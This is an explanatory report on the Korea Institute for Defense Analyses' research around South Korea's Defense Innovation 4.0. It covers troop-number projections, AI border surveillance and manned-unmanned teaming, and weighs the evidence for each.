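# KIDA's research on South Korea's Defense Innovation 4.0 and AI-enabled forces

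## What is KIDA, and what was Defense Innovation 4.0 meant to do?

The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA) is a government-funded research institute in Seoul that works for South Korea's Ministry of National Defense. The Yoon Suk-yeol government conceived Defense Innovation 4.0, its defense reform plan, in 2022 and issued it as a basic plan in March 2023. The plan's stated goal was an "AI science and technology force", a military whose advantage comes more from AI, unmanned systems and related technology than from troop numbers. Troops were becoming harder to find because South Korea relies mostly on conscripts, and fewer young men reach military age each year. KIDA researchers have written about several parts of the plan, and the institute also examines large weapons projects before the government funds them.

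### The institute and its work

KIDA is a non-profit founded in 1979, according to the research directory On Think Tanks. It has its own statute, the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses Act. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI) lists this act among the laws and decrees in the defense ministry's field, along with the act for the Agency for Defense Development, the state weapons laboratory. KIDA is therefore a separate body from the ministry, although it exists to serve it.

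According to the Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper*, KIDA's duties range from military strategy, force buildup and the choice of weapons to the defense workforce, budgets, technology management and information systems. KIDA's English website lists five research centers that divide this work: security and strategy, military analysis and planning, human resource management, defense resource management, and defense acquisition and requirements analysis. Two further groups deal with information systems and data. The institute therefore studies both how many soldiers the country can recruit and which drones it should buy, but in different centers.

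Project feasibility studies are the clearest public example of how KIDA's research reaches policy. They review the need, cost and technical readiness of a large defense project before it gets money. In 2021 the navy wanted a light aircraft carrier, and Asia Business Daily's *ADD, Establishment of Missile Research Institute for Hyunmoo-4 Development* reports that two studies were to precede a decision. The Korean Association of International Politics would examine, for 100 million won, how the ship would operate and whether the country needed it, and would finish in October. KIDA would check the total cost and leave the decision to others. Its study would run from May to August, ending two months before the other one so that the results were ready for the government's budget proposal to the National Assembly. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration, which buys weapons, would report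 the interim and final results of both studies to the Assembly.

### What KIDA publishes

KIDA carries out more than 200 research projects a year by its own count, though On Think Tanks puts the figure at over 150. Outsiders see a small part of this work. Since 2019 the institute has published *KIDA Brief*, a series of short summaries of the main findings and recommendations from selected projects. In mid-2026 the five titles on KIDA's English homepage all dated from 2023, covering air force maintenance depots, the cyber workforce, missile deterrence, the costing of maintenance contracts and joint command systems. Much of the rest goes only to the client. In a 2026 job description, KIDA asks applicants to understand how technology trends affect defense innovation and to be strict about information security.

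KIDA has two English-language publications for readers abroad. *The Korean Journal of Defense Analysis*, launched in 1989, covers foreign policy and security in the Asia-Pacific region. The titles in its second issue of 2026 concern alliances, nuclear weapons, China and the South China Sea, and none is about AI. The *ROK Defense Policy Newsletter* goes to Korea specialists and overseas policy readers, including members and staff of the US Congress.

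The most useful series on Defense Innovation 4.0 is *KIDA Defense Issues & Analyses*, a Korean-language weekly of short papers. A typical example is issue 1977, of 29 January 2024, *유･무인복합체계(MUM-T) 발전방향에 대한 소고* ("Thoughts on the development of manned-unmanned teaming"), in which Na and Kim (2024) discuss how crewed and uncrewed systems can carry out one mission together. Neighboring issues cover reserve officer recruitment, soldiers from multicultural families and counseling by video. Na and Kim, who come from different KIDA centers, cite journal articles, reports by other institutes and published government plans, but no internal KIDA studies. Anyone can therefore check their argument, but the paper doesn't show what the institute's commissioned work on the same subject concluded.

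The issue closes with a notice that its contents are the authors' personal opinions and not the institute's official view. A recommendation by Na and Kim therefore carries the weight of two specialists with good access to the subject, but it does not commit KIDA, let alone the ministry.

### The ministry's case for a new plan

Defense Innovation 4.0 began with an assessment of earlier reforms. South Korean governments have reformed the armed forces about once per presidency, a history that Yang Uk of the Asan Institute, a private think tank in Seoul, summarizes in Yang (2022), *AI 드론봇, 유·무인 복합군으로 미래 위협 막아야* ("AI drone-bots and a manned-unmanned force must stop future threats"). The Roh Moo-hyun government's Defense Reform 2020 aimed to cut the force from 690,000 troops in 2000 to about 500,000. The government planned to have fewer but stronger corps and divisions and to make up for the missing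 troops with advanced weapons. Replacing soldiers with technology was therefore official policy well before Defense Innovation 4.0.

In a 2022 concept paper, *국방혁신 4.0* ("Defense Innovation 4.0"), the Ministry of National Defense's Defense Reform Office concluded that the reforms since 2006 had made a cumbersome military somewhat lighter. But they had only limited success in replacing quantity with high-technology quality, which the office called the essence of reform. It blamed the old approach for proceeding gradually, so as to leave no gap in security, and for covering every field of defense at once. Both made it hard to bring in fast-moving civilian technology.

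This is an unusually frank admission from the office responsible for reform, though the office also had a new plan to promote and gave no measure of quality by which to test the claim. It faulted the old reforms for trying to cover everything, yet it defined Defense Innovation 4.0 as a redesign of "all fields" of defense. The paper proposes a strategy of "selection and concentration", under which the ministry would choose a few tasks in key technologies and focus on them. A second strategy is to fund plans and produce changes that combat units notice, with experiments to supply the data. A third is to win support from the public, the press and the Assembly.

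The "4.0" refers to the fourth industrial revolution, a common label for AI, big data, robotics and related technologies. It also marks the plan as the fourth great change in the country's defense, after the plans of the 1980s and 1990s and the "defense reform" of the 2000s. The ministry reaches that count only by treating defense reform as a single change, whereas Yang lists four separate reform plans under four presidents, from Roh Moo-hyun to Moon Jae-in.

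### Five fields, in two different orders

The concept paper divided the work into five fields. The ministry put research, development and weapons acquisition first because it believed that civilian companies were ahead of the military in AI and robotics and that existing laws and procedures kept their products out. The second field, the technical base, covered AI and digital tools throughout the military, networks for unmanned systems, and closer technological cooperation with the United States. The third was military structure and management, including a review of how large the standing force should be. The fourth was strategy and operational concepts, and the fifth was the advanced weapons themselves. The office promised to complete a basic plan by working out detailed tasks for each field.

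The eventual plan used a different order. The ministry's English summary, *Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology*, also has five fields, with sixteen numbered tasks among them, but it begins with North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles.

| Subject | Concept paper, 2022 | Basic plan, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean nuclear and missile threat | Part of the fifth field | First field |
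| Strategy and operational concepts | Fourth field | Second field |
| Advanced weapons and unmanned systems | Fifth field | Third field |
| Military structure | Third field, with defense management | Fourth field, with education and training |
| Research, development and acquisition | First field | Fifth field |
| AI and digital base | Second field | No field of its own; AI infrastructure joins research and acquisition |

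In 2022, the fifth field addressed the North Korean threat in a single sentence, which called for a Strategic Command and a larger three-axis system. The three axes are the abilities to strike North Korean missiles before launch, intercept them in flight and retaliate massively after an attack. The plan made these the ministry's first three tasks, with AI to support decisions and unmanned systems to carry out strikes. It moved the reform of research and acquisition, which had come first in the concept paper, to the end of the list.

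The new order of the fields is evidence of what the ministry wanted to stress, but it is little evidence of spending, because neither the concept paper nor the English summary gives budget figures for each field. The substance of the fields changed less than their order. The third field still centers on a combat system of crewed and uncrewed units, which the ministry meant to introduce in stages. It adds space, cyber and electromagnetic operations and a command network linking all the services. The fifth field provides for a Defense AI Center in 2024, a larger research budget and a much shorter process for turning a requirement into a weapon.

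That last promise relates to KIDA's own work. The ministry intended to save time partly by "optimizing verification and analysis phases", and feasibility studies are one kind of analysis that a weapons project goes through. The summary does not specify which reviews the ministry meant.

The ministry expected the plan to end the manpower shortage by creating a military structure that needs fewer troops and relies on manned-unmanned systems. But the plan's ninth task, under military structure, was still to "estimate the scale of future standing forces", so the ministry had announced that technology would close the gap before it settled how large a force the technology would have to support. In explaining why the plan was needed, the ministry put South Korean AI technology at 87.8% of the American level and treated it as the opportunity that would offset a falling birth rate and a more dangerous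 neighborhood.

### KIDA's documented part in the plan

The concept paper bears the name of the ministry's Defense Reform Office, and neither it nor the English summary of the basic plan mentions KIDA. KIDA has not said in any known publication that it drafted the plan or was commissioned to do so.

KIDA's closest documented role was in a related plan. In November 2021 the ministry formed a task force on defense science and technology. The ministry's *2023-2037 국방과학기술혁신 기본계획* ("Basic Plan for Defense Science and Technology Innovation") lists KIDA as a member, along with the science and industry ministries, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the armed services, the acquisition agency and the Agency for Defense Development. The task force held its first working meeting in February 2022 and four more between March and May. A diagram in the Basic Plan shows that plan and the Defense Innovation 4.0 plan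 in the same system of planning papers. But the task force started work before Yoon won the presidency, KIDA was one of many members, and the Basic Plan does not record what KIDA contributed.

Two of the 2023 summaries in *KIDA Brief* also concern tasks in the plan, namely the three-axis system and joint command for operations across all domains. It is unclear from the titles whether those studies fed into the plan, followed from it or had nothing to do with it. Na and Kim, writing in KIDA's own series in 2024, describe manned-unmanned teaming as a major task that "our" defense ministry had adopted, but do not credit the institute with any part in that choice. Given KIDA's function, it would be surprising if the ministry had never consulted it, but the public record does not show what part, if any, KIDA had in the plan.

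### After the change of government

Lee Jae-myung succeeded Yoon in June 2025, and the new government is preparing its own reform plan. The National Defense Reform Act, in its December 2022 text, already provides for a basic plan (Article 5) and a reform committee (Article 6). In June 2026 the defense ministry held a seminar on force structure, command and budgets, which Oh (2026) covered in *국방부, '국방개혁 세미나'… 중장기 전력 재편 청사진 공개* ("Ministry holds defense reform seminar"). On 5 August Defense Minister Ahn Gyu-back presented Lee with a plan for fewer active-duty troops and a larger share of officers and NCOs by 2040, which NewsTomato's *2040년까지 단계적 병력 감축* (2026) ("Phased troop cuts by 2040") calls a second defense reform.

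Recruitment is the most visible departure from the Yoon plan. President Lee wants a "selective" volunteer system. In his Armed Forces Day speech of 1 October, printed by NewsTomato, he promised young people a choice between short service as an ordinary soldier and a longer term as a technically trained NCO. Lee Kang-jin (2026) reports in *대통령 띄운 '선택 모병제'* ("The president's selective enlistment") that the presidential office had said in August it would settle the details by the end of the year and start the system in 2027.

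The idea of the force has hardly changed. In 2022 the Defense Reform Office expected AI-based manned-unmanned combat systems to make a "manpower-saving" military structure a reality. In the first part of *군대가 바뀐다* ("The military is changing"), Song (2026) uses the same Korean terms to describe the ministry's goal for 2040, a "manpower-saving" structure reinforced by AI-based manned-unmanned combat systems.

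The status of the name is less clear. In April 2026, ten months into Lee's term, *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support* (Hwang, 2026) still described an army study of robots for logistics and medical units as part of "Defense Innovation 4.0". Song's August article on the 2040 force does not use the name. The ministry is not known to have announced that it withdrew the Yoon plan, and Song reported in the fourth part of the series that it was still drafting the successor in early September.

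## How far can AI and unmanned systems make up for fewer soldiers?

AI and unmanned systems can replace some soldiers, but the clearest saving the defense ministry has proposed is much smaller than the expected loss of troops. South Korea had about 450,000 active-duty troops in 2025 and may have only 350,000 to 365,000 by 2040. The ministry's proposal to use AI surveillance on the border with North Korea would free about 16,000 posts. Unmanned systems also need skilled people to run them, and the military is already short of officers and NCOs. KIDA's main public contribution to the subject is a projection of troop numbers by Jo Gwan-ho, a senior research fellow there.

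### Jo Gwan-ho's projection

Jo's study, *병역자원 감소 시대의 국방정책 방향* ("Defense policy directions in an era of declining conscription resources"), appeared in 2023. Newspapers covered it that October, though *Can Korea tackle shrinking military manpower?* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2023) dates it to July. KIDA's English homepage does not list it among its research summaries. The fullest public account is the National Assembly Library's *데이터로 보는 병역자원* (2023) ("Conscription resources in data"), which reproduces Jo's figures for each year from 2023 to 2038.

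Jo estimated how many troops the armed forces could maintain under current policy. Jo assumed that Army conscripts would still serve 18 months and that the military would keep 200,000 officers and NCOs. Jo also assumed that 87% of men examined, excluding those due for re-examination, would be fit for active duty, and that another 13,000 men would go to local reserve or supplementary service. The fitness rate is close to the 2022 rate of about 86%, calculated from the Library's data.

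On these assumptions, the standing force would average about 470,000 for ten years, then fall to 451,000 in 2035 and 396,000 in 2038. By then officers and NCOs would outnumber conscripts, 200,000 to 196,000. The Library and the newspapers report only this scenario and none of Jo's recommendations.

The long plateau and the sudden drop follow the conscription pool, the men who reach age 20 in a given year. Song gives the ministry's figures as 332,000 in 2019, 257,000 in 2022 and 228,000 in 2035. The pool had already shrunk to about 230,000 by 2025, so it should barely change over the next ten years. But the ministry expects it to fall to 120,000 by 2043. The Defense Reform Office's 2022 concept paper calls the fall that starts in 2035 a second "population cliff". Fewer men than this will be conscripted, because some fail the medical examination, do alternative service or become officers.

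According to The Asia Business Daily's *Shrinking Military Forces... Defense Industry Bears Heavy Burden in Advanced Weapon Development*, Jo also found that the force had already shrunk from 690,000 troops in 2002 to 480,000 at the end of 2022. It stayed above 600,000 until 2017, then fell to 570,000 in 2018 and 510,000 in 2021. The English article mistakenly says the old "600,000-strong army" had "decreased to 120,000", which is actually the size of the fall from 600,000 to 480,000.

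The authorized strength in 2022 was 500,000, and the ministry's white paper for that year put the standing force at roughly the same number. Jo's count was 20,000 lower. The difference between authorized and actual strength has confused the debate since. In 2024 the National Assembly Budget Office still expected a force of 500,000 to become hard to maintain "from next year", according to Yang Nakgyu's *Maintaining 500,000 Troops Will Be Difficult from Next Year*, although by Jo's count the force had dropped below that level two years earlier.

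The range of 350,000 to 365,000 for 2040 also comes from Yang Nakgyu's article and assumes that the current conscription system continues. It is consistent with Jo's projection that the force will lose about 19,000 people in 2038, since two more years at that rate would leave about 358,000.

### Why the force is already smaller than Jo projected

The standing force had shrunk to 450,000 by July 2025, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Jo's projection does not reach that level until 2035. Reuters' *S. Korea's Military Shrinks 20% in Six Years* (2025) attributes the fall since 2019 largely to the shortage of young men. But Jo had already allowed for that shortage, so it can't easily explain why the force is about 20,000 below the projection.

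A shortage of officers and NCOs probably explains why the force is smaller than Jo projected. They make up about 40% of the standing force, or roughly 180,000 people, which is 20,000 fewer than Jo assumed. The other 60%, about 270,000 people, are conscripts, and that number is close to Jo's projection. The percentages are rounded and the counts come from different times of year, so the match may be partly coincidence. But Particle.news' *South Korea's Military Faces 50,000-Troop Shortfall After Force Shrinks 20%* also supports this explanation. It reports a ministry estimate that the force was 50,000 short of what it needed, including about 21,000 NCOs.

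AI and other technology are mainly supposed to make up for missing conscripts, but so far the military has fallen behind Jo's projection for the group it will need most if it relies on more complicated equipment.

### What AI surveillance could save on the border

Shin Seung-ki, a senior analyst at KIDA, argues in Korea Pro's *Artificial intelligence takes center stage in South Korea's defense strategy* (2024) that AI surveillance could greatly reduce the number of troops who watch the border, and that the military should adopt it quickly because it will lose troops anyway. Soldiers on watch get tired and misjudge what they see, and an automated system could reduce those errors. Shin adds that the system must first meet military standards and pass its evaluations. Shin made these comments to a journalist, and KIDA is not known to have published an estimate of how many posts such a system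 would replace.

The army's 5th Infantry Division began switching to AI surveillance in 2022. It has cameras that travel along the fence on rails and respond to alerts, radar that can detect movement behind foliage, and thermal devices that distinguish people from animals. Under the ministry's concept, a mobile unit responds when AI detects something unusual, so soldiers no longer have to stand along the whole fence. Military authorities expect a company of about 100 soldiers to do the work of a battalion of about 500.

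Korea Pro also cites a policy study that found a false alarm rate of 1%. A low rate saves manpower because fewer patrols have to check false alarms. But before the military can safely remove the guards, it also has to know how often the system misses an intruder, and Korea Pro doesn't give that figure.

Defense Minister Ahn Gyu-back aims to cut the number of guards at the general outposts, the army's line of guard positions near the Demilitarized Zone, from 22,000 to about 6,000 by around 2040. The operational effects would be reviewed at each stage. If the armed forces shrink from 450,000 troops to between 350,000 and 365,000, the 16,000 posts freed would cover between 16% and 19% of the loss. Some of those posts may not disappear, since the ministry plans to create new security brigades at corps level as part of the same change.

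Korea Pro puts the number of troops who guard the border at about 100,000, compared with the 22,000 covered by Ahn's target. If one soldier could do the work of five across that group, the military would need 80,000 fewer troops, which would nearly close the gap. But the five-to-one ratio is a projection for surveillance duty, and the ministry has not proposed cuts on that scale. Even at the outposts, Ahn's target would leave 6,000 guards, more than the 4,400 the ratio implies.

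Border surveillance is also one of the easier jobs to automate. Yang Uk of the Asan Institute told Korea Pro that it was a "logical starting point" because the military already had plenty of data from places like the 5th Division's sector. The remaining savings would have to come from jobs such as reconnaissance, transport and strikes. The ministry wants about thirty times as many drones by 2040, but Song notes that it has disclosed neither its current number nor its target. Without those numbers, outsiders can't work out how many soldiers the drones might replace.

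### The people that unmanned systems need

The main objection to counting on these savings is that unmanned systems still need people. Song illustrates this with the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone. A pilot on the ground flies it, and another crew member operates its sensors and weapons. The system also needs a ground station, a satellite link and maintenance staff. In June 2026 the US Marine Corps created its first unit dedicated to maintaining large drones. More drones also mean more work for intelligence analysts and for the specialists who protect communications from jamming and cyberattack.

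The Reaper is an extreme case. A small disposable drone needs much less support, and the ministry hopes ordinary soldiers will learn to use one like a personal weapon. Its "500,000 drone warriors" program is meant to give them all basic training, for which the ministry planned to supply 11,265 commercial drones in 2026. A fixed camera on a fence needs no pilot. So the objection does not refute Shin's claim about the border, but it makes it unlikely that thirty times as many drones would allow a proportional cut in troops.

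AI and unmanned systems also affect which troops the military can do without. Standing guard takes little training, while repairing a radar or checking what an AI system has identified takes a lot. A conscript who leaves after 18 months has little time to learn and practice such work. Unmanned systems may therefore reduce the need for conscripts while increasing the need for long-serving NCOs.

### The ministry's 2026 proposals

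The ministry drew the same conclusion in proposals it presented at its seminar on 9 June 2026. NewsTomato's *2040년까지 군 간부 비율 63%·단기 장교 복무기간 단축 추진* (2026) ("Officers and NCOs to reach 63% by 2040, with shorter terms for short-service officers") reports that the ministry wants to raise the share of officers and NCOs in the standing force from 40% to 63% by 2040, while the share of conscripts would fall from 60% to 37%. The ministry would make small cuts each year, in three phases, and coordinate them with new equipment and changes to units.

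According to NewsTomato, the presentations came from Cha Won-jun, who heads reform planning at the ministry; Lee In-gu, who heads personnel planning there; and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The report mentions no presenter from KIDA. KIDA researchers may have attended or done background work, but there is no public evidence that they shaped the proposals.

The ministry also plans to reduce total defense manpower to about 500,000. NewsTomato puts the current total at 580,000, while Song puts it at 560,000. Song says the total includes civilian employees and standing reservists, who are part-time soldiers with regular duties. Oh (2026), in *64년 만의 병 계급 대수술…'3계급 전환'·병력 50만 구조로 간다* ("Biggest overhaul of conscript ranks in 64 years"), describes the same 500,000 as the overall number of troops. That is easy to confuse with the old goal of a 500,000-strong standing force, which was still in the December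 2022 text of the National Defense Reform Act. The new goal would allow a much smaller standing force.

No official figure for the size of the standing force in 2040 is known, so the number of officers and NCOs the ministry would need depends on the size assumed. The table shows four illustrative cases, starting from about 180,000 officers and NCOs today.

| Standing force in 2040 | Officers and NCOs (63%) | Change from about 180,000 | Conscripts (37%) |
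|---|---|---|---|
| 286,000 | 180,000 | None | 106,000 |
| 350,000 | 220,000 | +40,000 | 130,000 |
| 365,000 | 230,000 | +50,000 | 135,000 |
| 400,000 | 252,000 | +72,000 | 148,000 |

The first row shows that the ministry could reach 63% without adding any officers or NCOs, by letting the number of conscripts fall. Part of the change will happen this way regardless. In Jo's projection, officers and NCOs make up just over half of the force in 2038, although their number never rises. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of success unless the ministry also says how large the force should be.

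### Can the military recruit enough officers and NCOs?

A force of 350,000 would need about 40,000 more officers and NCOs, or almost 3,000 more every year until 2040, on top of replacements for those who leave. Recent recruitment is far below that. In *ROTC 임관 충족률 78%, 부사관은 계획의 절반… 초급간부 '양성 절벽'* ("ROTC at 78% of target, NCOs at half of plan", 2026), Oh reports that the army commissioned 78% of the officers it wanted from its university training program in 2026. The rate had fallen for four years in a row, even though the army had meanwhile lowered its target by about 500. The number of new NCOs was around half of the plan for the third year running.

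Applications to become officers and NCOs were falling before the current reform. According to National Assembly Library data, 12,359 people applied to become officers through the university and officer candidate programs in 2022, 46.5% fewer than in 2017. NCO applications fell by 32.9% over the same period, to 34,869. These drops are much too steep for the birth rate alone to explain, and young people had also become less interested in these jobs.

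The government's main answer is President Lee's selective volunteer scheme, which would keep conscription but offer education and job prospects to those who serve a longer term as technical NCOs. The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026) reports that the ministry hopes to fill around 50,000 technical posts. That would be enough for a standing force of up to 365,000, if the posts are additional and the ministry can fill them. But the volunteers would come from the same shrinking pool of young men as the conscripts, so the scheme would help by keeping each volunteer in service longer.

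The ministry also wants to shorten the terms of short-service officers and add a fifth NCO rank to the current four. Shorter terms could make the job more attractive to students who would otherwise serve as conscripts. Each officer would also leave sooner, so the army would have to recruit more of them to fill the same number of posts.

### Longer service, women and reservists

Jo's projection holds the length of service constant, but it can also be used to estimate the effect of changing it. The number of conscripts in uniform is roughly the number who join each year multiplied by how long they stay. If all of Jo's 196,000 conscripts in 2038 served 18 months, a return to 21 months would add about 33,000 soldiers, twice as many as the border plan would free. A 24-month term would add about 65,000. This illustration is not a KIDA finding, and it ignores the slightly longer terms in the navy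 and air force.

Army service was 21 months until the Moon Jae-in government began to shorten it in 2018. According to the National Assembly Library, the official reasons were to lighten the burden on young men and to turn a military built on numbers into one built on science and technology. Kim Yeoul-soo of the Korea Institute for Military Affairs, which is separate from KIDA, told Lee Hyo-jin that longer service would be a feasible and relatively easy remedy. It looks harder politically because, as Yang Uk points out, South Korean politicians court young men and their families at elections by promising shorter service or a volunteer force.

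Kim also wants the government to discuss conscripting women. Women can currently serve only as volunteer officers or NCOs, and their share of those ranks rose from 4.6% in 2012 to 8.8% in 2022. Recruiting more of them would help where the military's shortages are worst, without changing conscription. The conscription agency's idea of drafting orphans and North Korean defectors, who are exempt, would add at most 950 people a year.

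The ministry also wants stronger reserves. In its reserve policy for 2026 to 2040, it cites the decline in manpower as one reason and envisions reserves nearly as strong as the standing force. No public KIDA study is known to recommend longer service, conscription for women or an all-volunteer force.

Some researchers question whether South Korea needs to replace all the soldiers it is losing. *패널자료 분석을 활용한 한국군 적정 병력규모에 관한 실증연구* (2023) ("An Empirical Study on the Determinants of Optimal Size of the Korean Military Force"), a journal article from outside KIDA, puts the suitable size at 329,000, below even the projections for 2040. The estimate comes from a statistical model in which defense spending, population and the level of weapons are the strongest factors, followed by the security threat and the recruitment system. Population is a weak guide to how many soldiers a country needs, because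 South Korea's falling birth rate does not shrink North Korea's army, which Lee Hyo-jin puts at about 1.14 million.

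## What did KIDA researchers conclude about manned-unmanned teaming?

Na and Kim concluded in January 2024 that the South Korean military needs manned-unmanned teaming, but that it will work only with dependable communications and AI that reduces the crew's workload. Their paper is KIDA's main public work on the subject. They base their argument on American practice and present no trial, simulation or cost estimate of their own. By November 2026, South Korea had flown a crewed jet in formation with an AI-piloted drone, and the army had demonstrated soldiers and robots attacking together. But the army was still short of operators and was still building the network to connect its machines.

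### What counts as teaming

Na and Kim define teaming as crewed and uncrewed systems working together and combining their strengths to fight more effectively and lose fewer people. This definition excludes a drone that flies its own mission or a crewed aircraft that fights alone.

This definition leaves out some automation that saves manpower. Kim Bo-kyoung (2026), in *Defense companies accelerate developing systems integrating manned, unmanned weapons*, describes the K9A2, a howitzer whose automatic turret and ammunition handling cut its crew to three or fewer. The definition excludes it because it doesn't team with anything. Na and Kim describe safer crews and faster attacks as the benefits of teaming, and never argue that it would let the military manage with fewer troops.

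South Korean institutions did not agree on a definition of manned-unmanned teaming. Baek and Bae (2023), researchers at the Korea National Defense University, collected seven definitions in *"인공지능 기반 유･무인 복합전투체계" 전력발전 방향* ("Force development for AI-based manned-unmanned combat systems"). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's definition included uncrewed systems that take over the missions of crewed ones, while the army's mentioned only combining the strengths of both.

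### Five levels of control

Na and Kim use the levels of interoperability (LOI) in STANAG 4586, a NATO standard they date to 1998, to describe how closely an aircraft and a drone work together.

| Level | What the crewed aircraft can do | Who flies the drone |
|---|---|---|
| LOI 1 | Exchange the drone's data indirectly | Someone else |
| LOI 2 | Exchange the drone's data directly | Someone else |
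| LOI 3 | Control and monitor the drone's sensors and other mission equipment | Someone else |
| LOI 4 | Control and monitor the drone itself, except for takeoff and landing | The aircraft's crew, once the drone is airborne |
| LOI 5 | Control and monitor the drone, including takeoff and landing | The aircraft's crew |

Their main example pairs the Apache, the US Army's attack helicopter, with the MQ-1C Gray Eagle drone. An Apache flies low, where small anti-aircraft weapons can hit it, and on its own it has to come within sight of a tank to attack it. With a Gray Eagle overhead, the helicopter can stay out of sight. The drone finds the tank from high altitude and sends the target information to the Apache over a data link, and the crew then fires a Hellfire missile. The Gray Eagle can also fire a Hellfire itself.

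The older AH-64D Apache is at level 2. Its crew can receive video directly from the drone and pass it to other Apaches and ground troops, but can't steer the drone or turn its camera. The newer AH-64E has a data link with a range of more than 50 km. Na and Kim put this helicopter at level 4 in one passage and at levels 3 to 4 in another, so its crew can at least control the drone's sensors and may be able to fly the drone.

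The crew can carry out the basic attack at level 2, with only the drone's video. At a higher level, it no longer has to ask a distant operator to look behind a ridge or follow a moving vehicle. Na and Kim write that teaming greatly shortens the time from detection to firing, but they give no figure, so the gain from seeing the drone's video can't be separated from the gain from controlling the drone.

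### Why more control means more work

Na and Kim write that pilots will have additional duties, depending on the level. An AH-64D crew has one more video feed to watch, while a crew at level 4 has to fly a second aircraft as it keeps its own helicopter close to the ground and looks out for threats. Na and Kim want AI that can fly several drones as a swarm, divide tasks among them, support the pilot's decisions and recognize targets automatically. They also want pilots to learn to control drones from the cockpit before the equipment enters service.

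The case for teaming depends on autonomy. A pilot who steers a drone by hand may miss the threat the drone was supposed to keep away. If a ground crew flies the drone instead, the pilot can concentrate, but the military needs as many drone operators as before. A drone that does most of its own flying avoids both problems.

The number of drones makes this more pressing, because nobody could steer a dozen by hand from a fighter cockpit. At an air show in July 2026, Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI), the country's main aircraft maker, presented a formation of one crewed KF-21 fighter, four combat drones and eight smaller air-launched drones, according to Shephard Media's *FIA 2026*.

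### South Korea's position in 2022 and 2023

Na and Kim took their Korean figures from the ministry's Basic Plan for Defense Science and Technology Innovation. Teaming received the most research money of the ten fields of "defense strategic technology" in 2022, with 11.0%. Space came next with 6.6%, followed by cyber and networks with 6.1%, propulsion with 5.4%, and sensors and electronic warfare with 5.0%.

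These percentages can't be shares of the ten fields' combined funding. The five largest add up to 34.1%, and if none of the others received more than 5.0%, all ten would total at most 59.1%. The 11.0% is probably a share of a larger budget, perhaps all defense research. Na and Kim don't specify which budget, but the ranking is the same either way.

Baek and Bae put South Korean defense technology at 79% of the American level, ninth in the world, and add that the gap was not closing. That figure covers defense technology in general and is lower than the 87.8% the ministry gave for AI alone. They also reproduce an assessment that places the country's teaming technology between applied research and practical use, so it needed more work before it could go into weapons. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *기술 수준 평가 기반 국방 항공 유·무인 복합체계 발전방안 연구* ("Developing airborne manned-unmanned systems on the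 basis of a technology assessment"), write that leading countries were already fielding such systems while South Korea struggled to obtain the technology. They work at the state institute for defense technology planning, whose reports Baek and Bae also use, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

The 2027 defense budget raises combined spending on AI and teaming by 56%, from 496.8 billion won to 772.7 billion, according to *韩国无人机作战体系加速成形* ("South Korea's drone combat system takes shape faster") by Liu Bei (2026), who writes for a Chinese military newspaper. Because Liu's figure includes AI, it can't be compared with the 11.0%.

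### What Na and Kim recommend

Na and Kim want communications, including satellite links, that can carry video and other information in any battlefield conditions. They don't specify how fast or how secure these links must be. Baek and Bae cite delay figures from an earlier paper in the same KIDA series as Na and Kim's, by Han Myung-soo and colleagues in 2022. The average delay is 0.5 seconds through a geostationary satellite and 0.025 seconds through satellites in low orbit. A drone flying at 360 km/h covers 50 meters during the longer delay and 2.5 meters during the shorter one. But worldwide coverage from low orbit takes more than 500 satellites, so Baek and Bae suggest using a commercial network first.

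Na and Kim ask for AI in the same recommendation as the links because the links are only useful if the pilot has time to use them. They expect much of that AI to come from civilian companies, so they also want startups to reach the military faster. Their model is the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office in Silicon Valley that funds commercial technology and simplifies procedures. They write that the Agency for Defense Development and large companies dominate defense research in South Korea, and that small firms are practically unable to contribute.

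Baek and Bae also want a long-term roadmap that begins by defining teaming. The US Army published its first drone roadmap in 2010, covering the years to 2035, and broader American plans for unmanned systems followed. They say the South Korean roadmap should include a standard platform, so that companies can design their products to fit it from the start and the military does not discover too late that it can't use them. For example, they suggest that the navy's unmanned boats for reconnaissance, mine warfare and combat could share one hull and carry different equipment.

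Na and Kim don't make clear whether their standard platform is a common aircraft, common software or a common way of exchanging data, and the difference now matters. The air force plans to pair foreign drones with its American-made F-35A, F-15K and KF-16 fighters, and Korean drones with the KF-21 and FA-50, as Oh (2026) reports in *공군 '로열 윙맨' 투트랙…F-35엔 외산, KF-21엔 국산 무인기 붙인다* ("Air force's two-track 'loyal wingman': foreign drones for the F-35, Korean ones for the KF-21"). That plan rules out a single type of drone for the whole air force, but it could still be compatible with a common data standard if the foreign suppliers accept one.

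### How strong is the evidence?

The paper is a desk study in which Na and Kim describe American practice, draw lessons from it and apply them to South Korea. Their sources on the Apache include a 2018 article in a Korean defense magazine and a 2021 conference paper. They don't discuss failed American projects or what teaming cost, and they don't show that the policies they recommend are the reason American teaming worked.

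Na and Kim also don't ask whether the Gray Eagle example would work as well in Korea. The drone has to survive above the battlefield and keep its link to the helicopter. Baek and Bae expect an enemy to jam and deceive the networks that connect crewed and uncrewed systems. Na and Kim seem to have seen this danger too, since they demand communications that work in any conditions, but they don't estimate how often a link would fail or describe what the crew should do when it does.

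A more serious omission concerns automatic target recognition. Na and Kim recommend it to lighten the pilot's load, but they don't discuss how often it might be wrong or who would be responsible for a mistake. In their example, the crew fires at a tank it can't see directly. If software has also identified the tank, the crew is relying on a machine both to find the target and to recognize it.

Baek and Bae cite 2022 work by other researchers, Hwang Seong-in and colleagues, who ran engineering simulations to develop tactics for using drones controlled from a crewed aircraft against enemy jets. No public KIDA study is known to simulate teaming, estimate its cost or report on a Korean trial, though KIDA may have done such work in its unpublished studies. The closest KIDA papers, such as Han's on satellites and one from 2023 on synthetic data for training military AI, deal with parts of the problem.

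### The ministry's three stages

Na and Kim's levels describe how much control a crew can have over a drone, while the Ministry of National Defense planned its progress by how much the drone can do without people. The ministry's English summary of Defense Innovation 4.0 lists three stages, starting with remote control from a center, followed by an "automation pilot", and then the spread of semi-automation and the introduction of full automation. "Pilot" presumably means a trial, so the middle stage would be a test of semi-autonomous systems. Selected units in each service would try the equipment before others received it.

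A crew's level of control and a drone's autonomy can vary independently. A helicopter crew might have level 5 control over a drone that can do nothing without instructions, which would be the most tiring combination. Na and Kim don't connect their levels with the ministry's stages, but their argument implies that drones should become more autonomous before crews take on more control.

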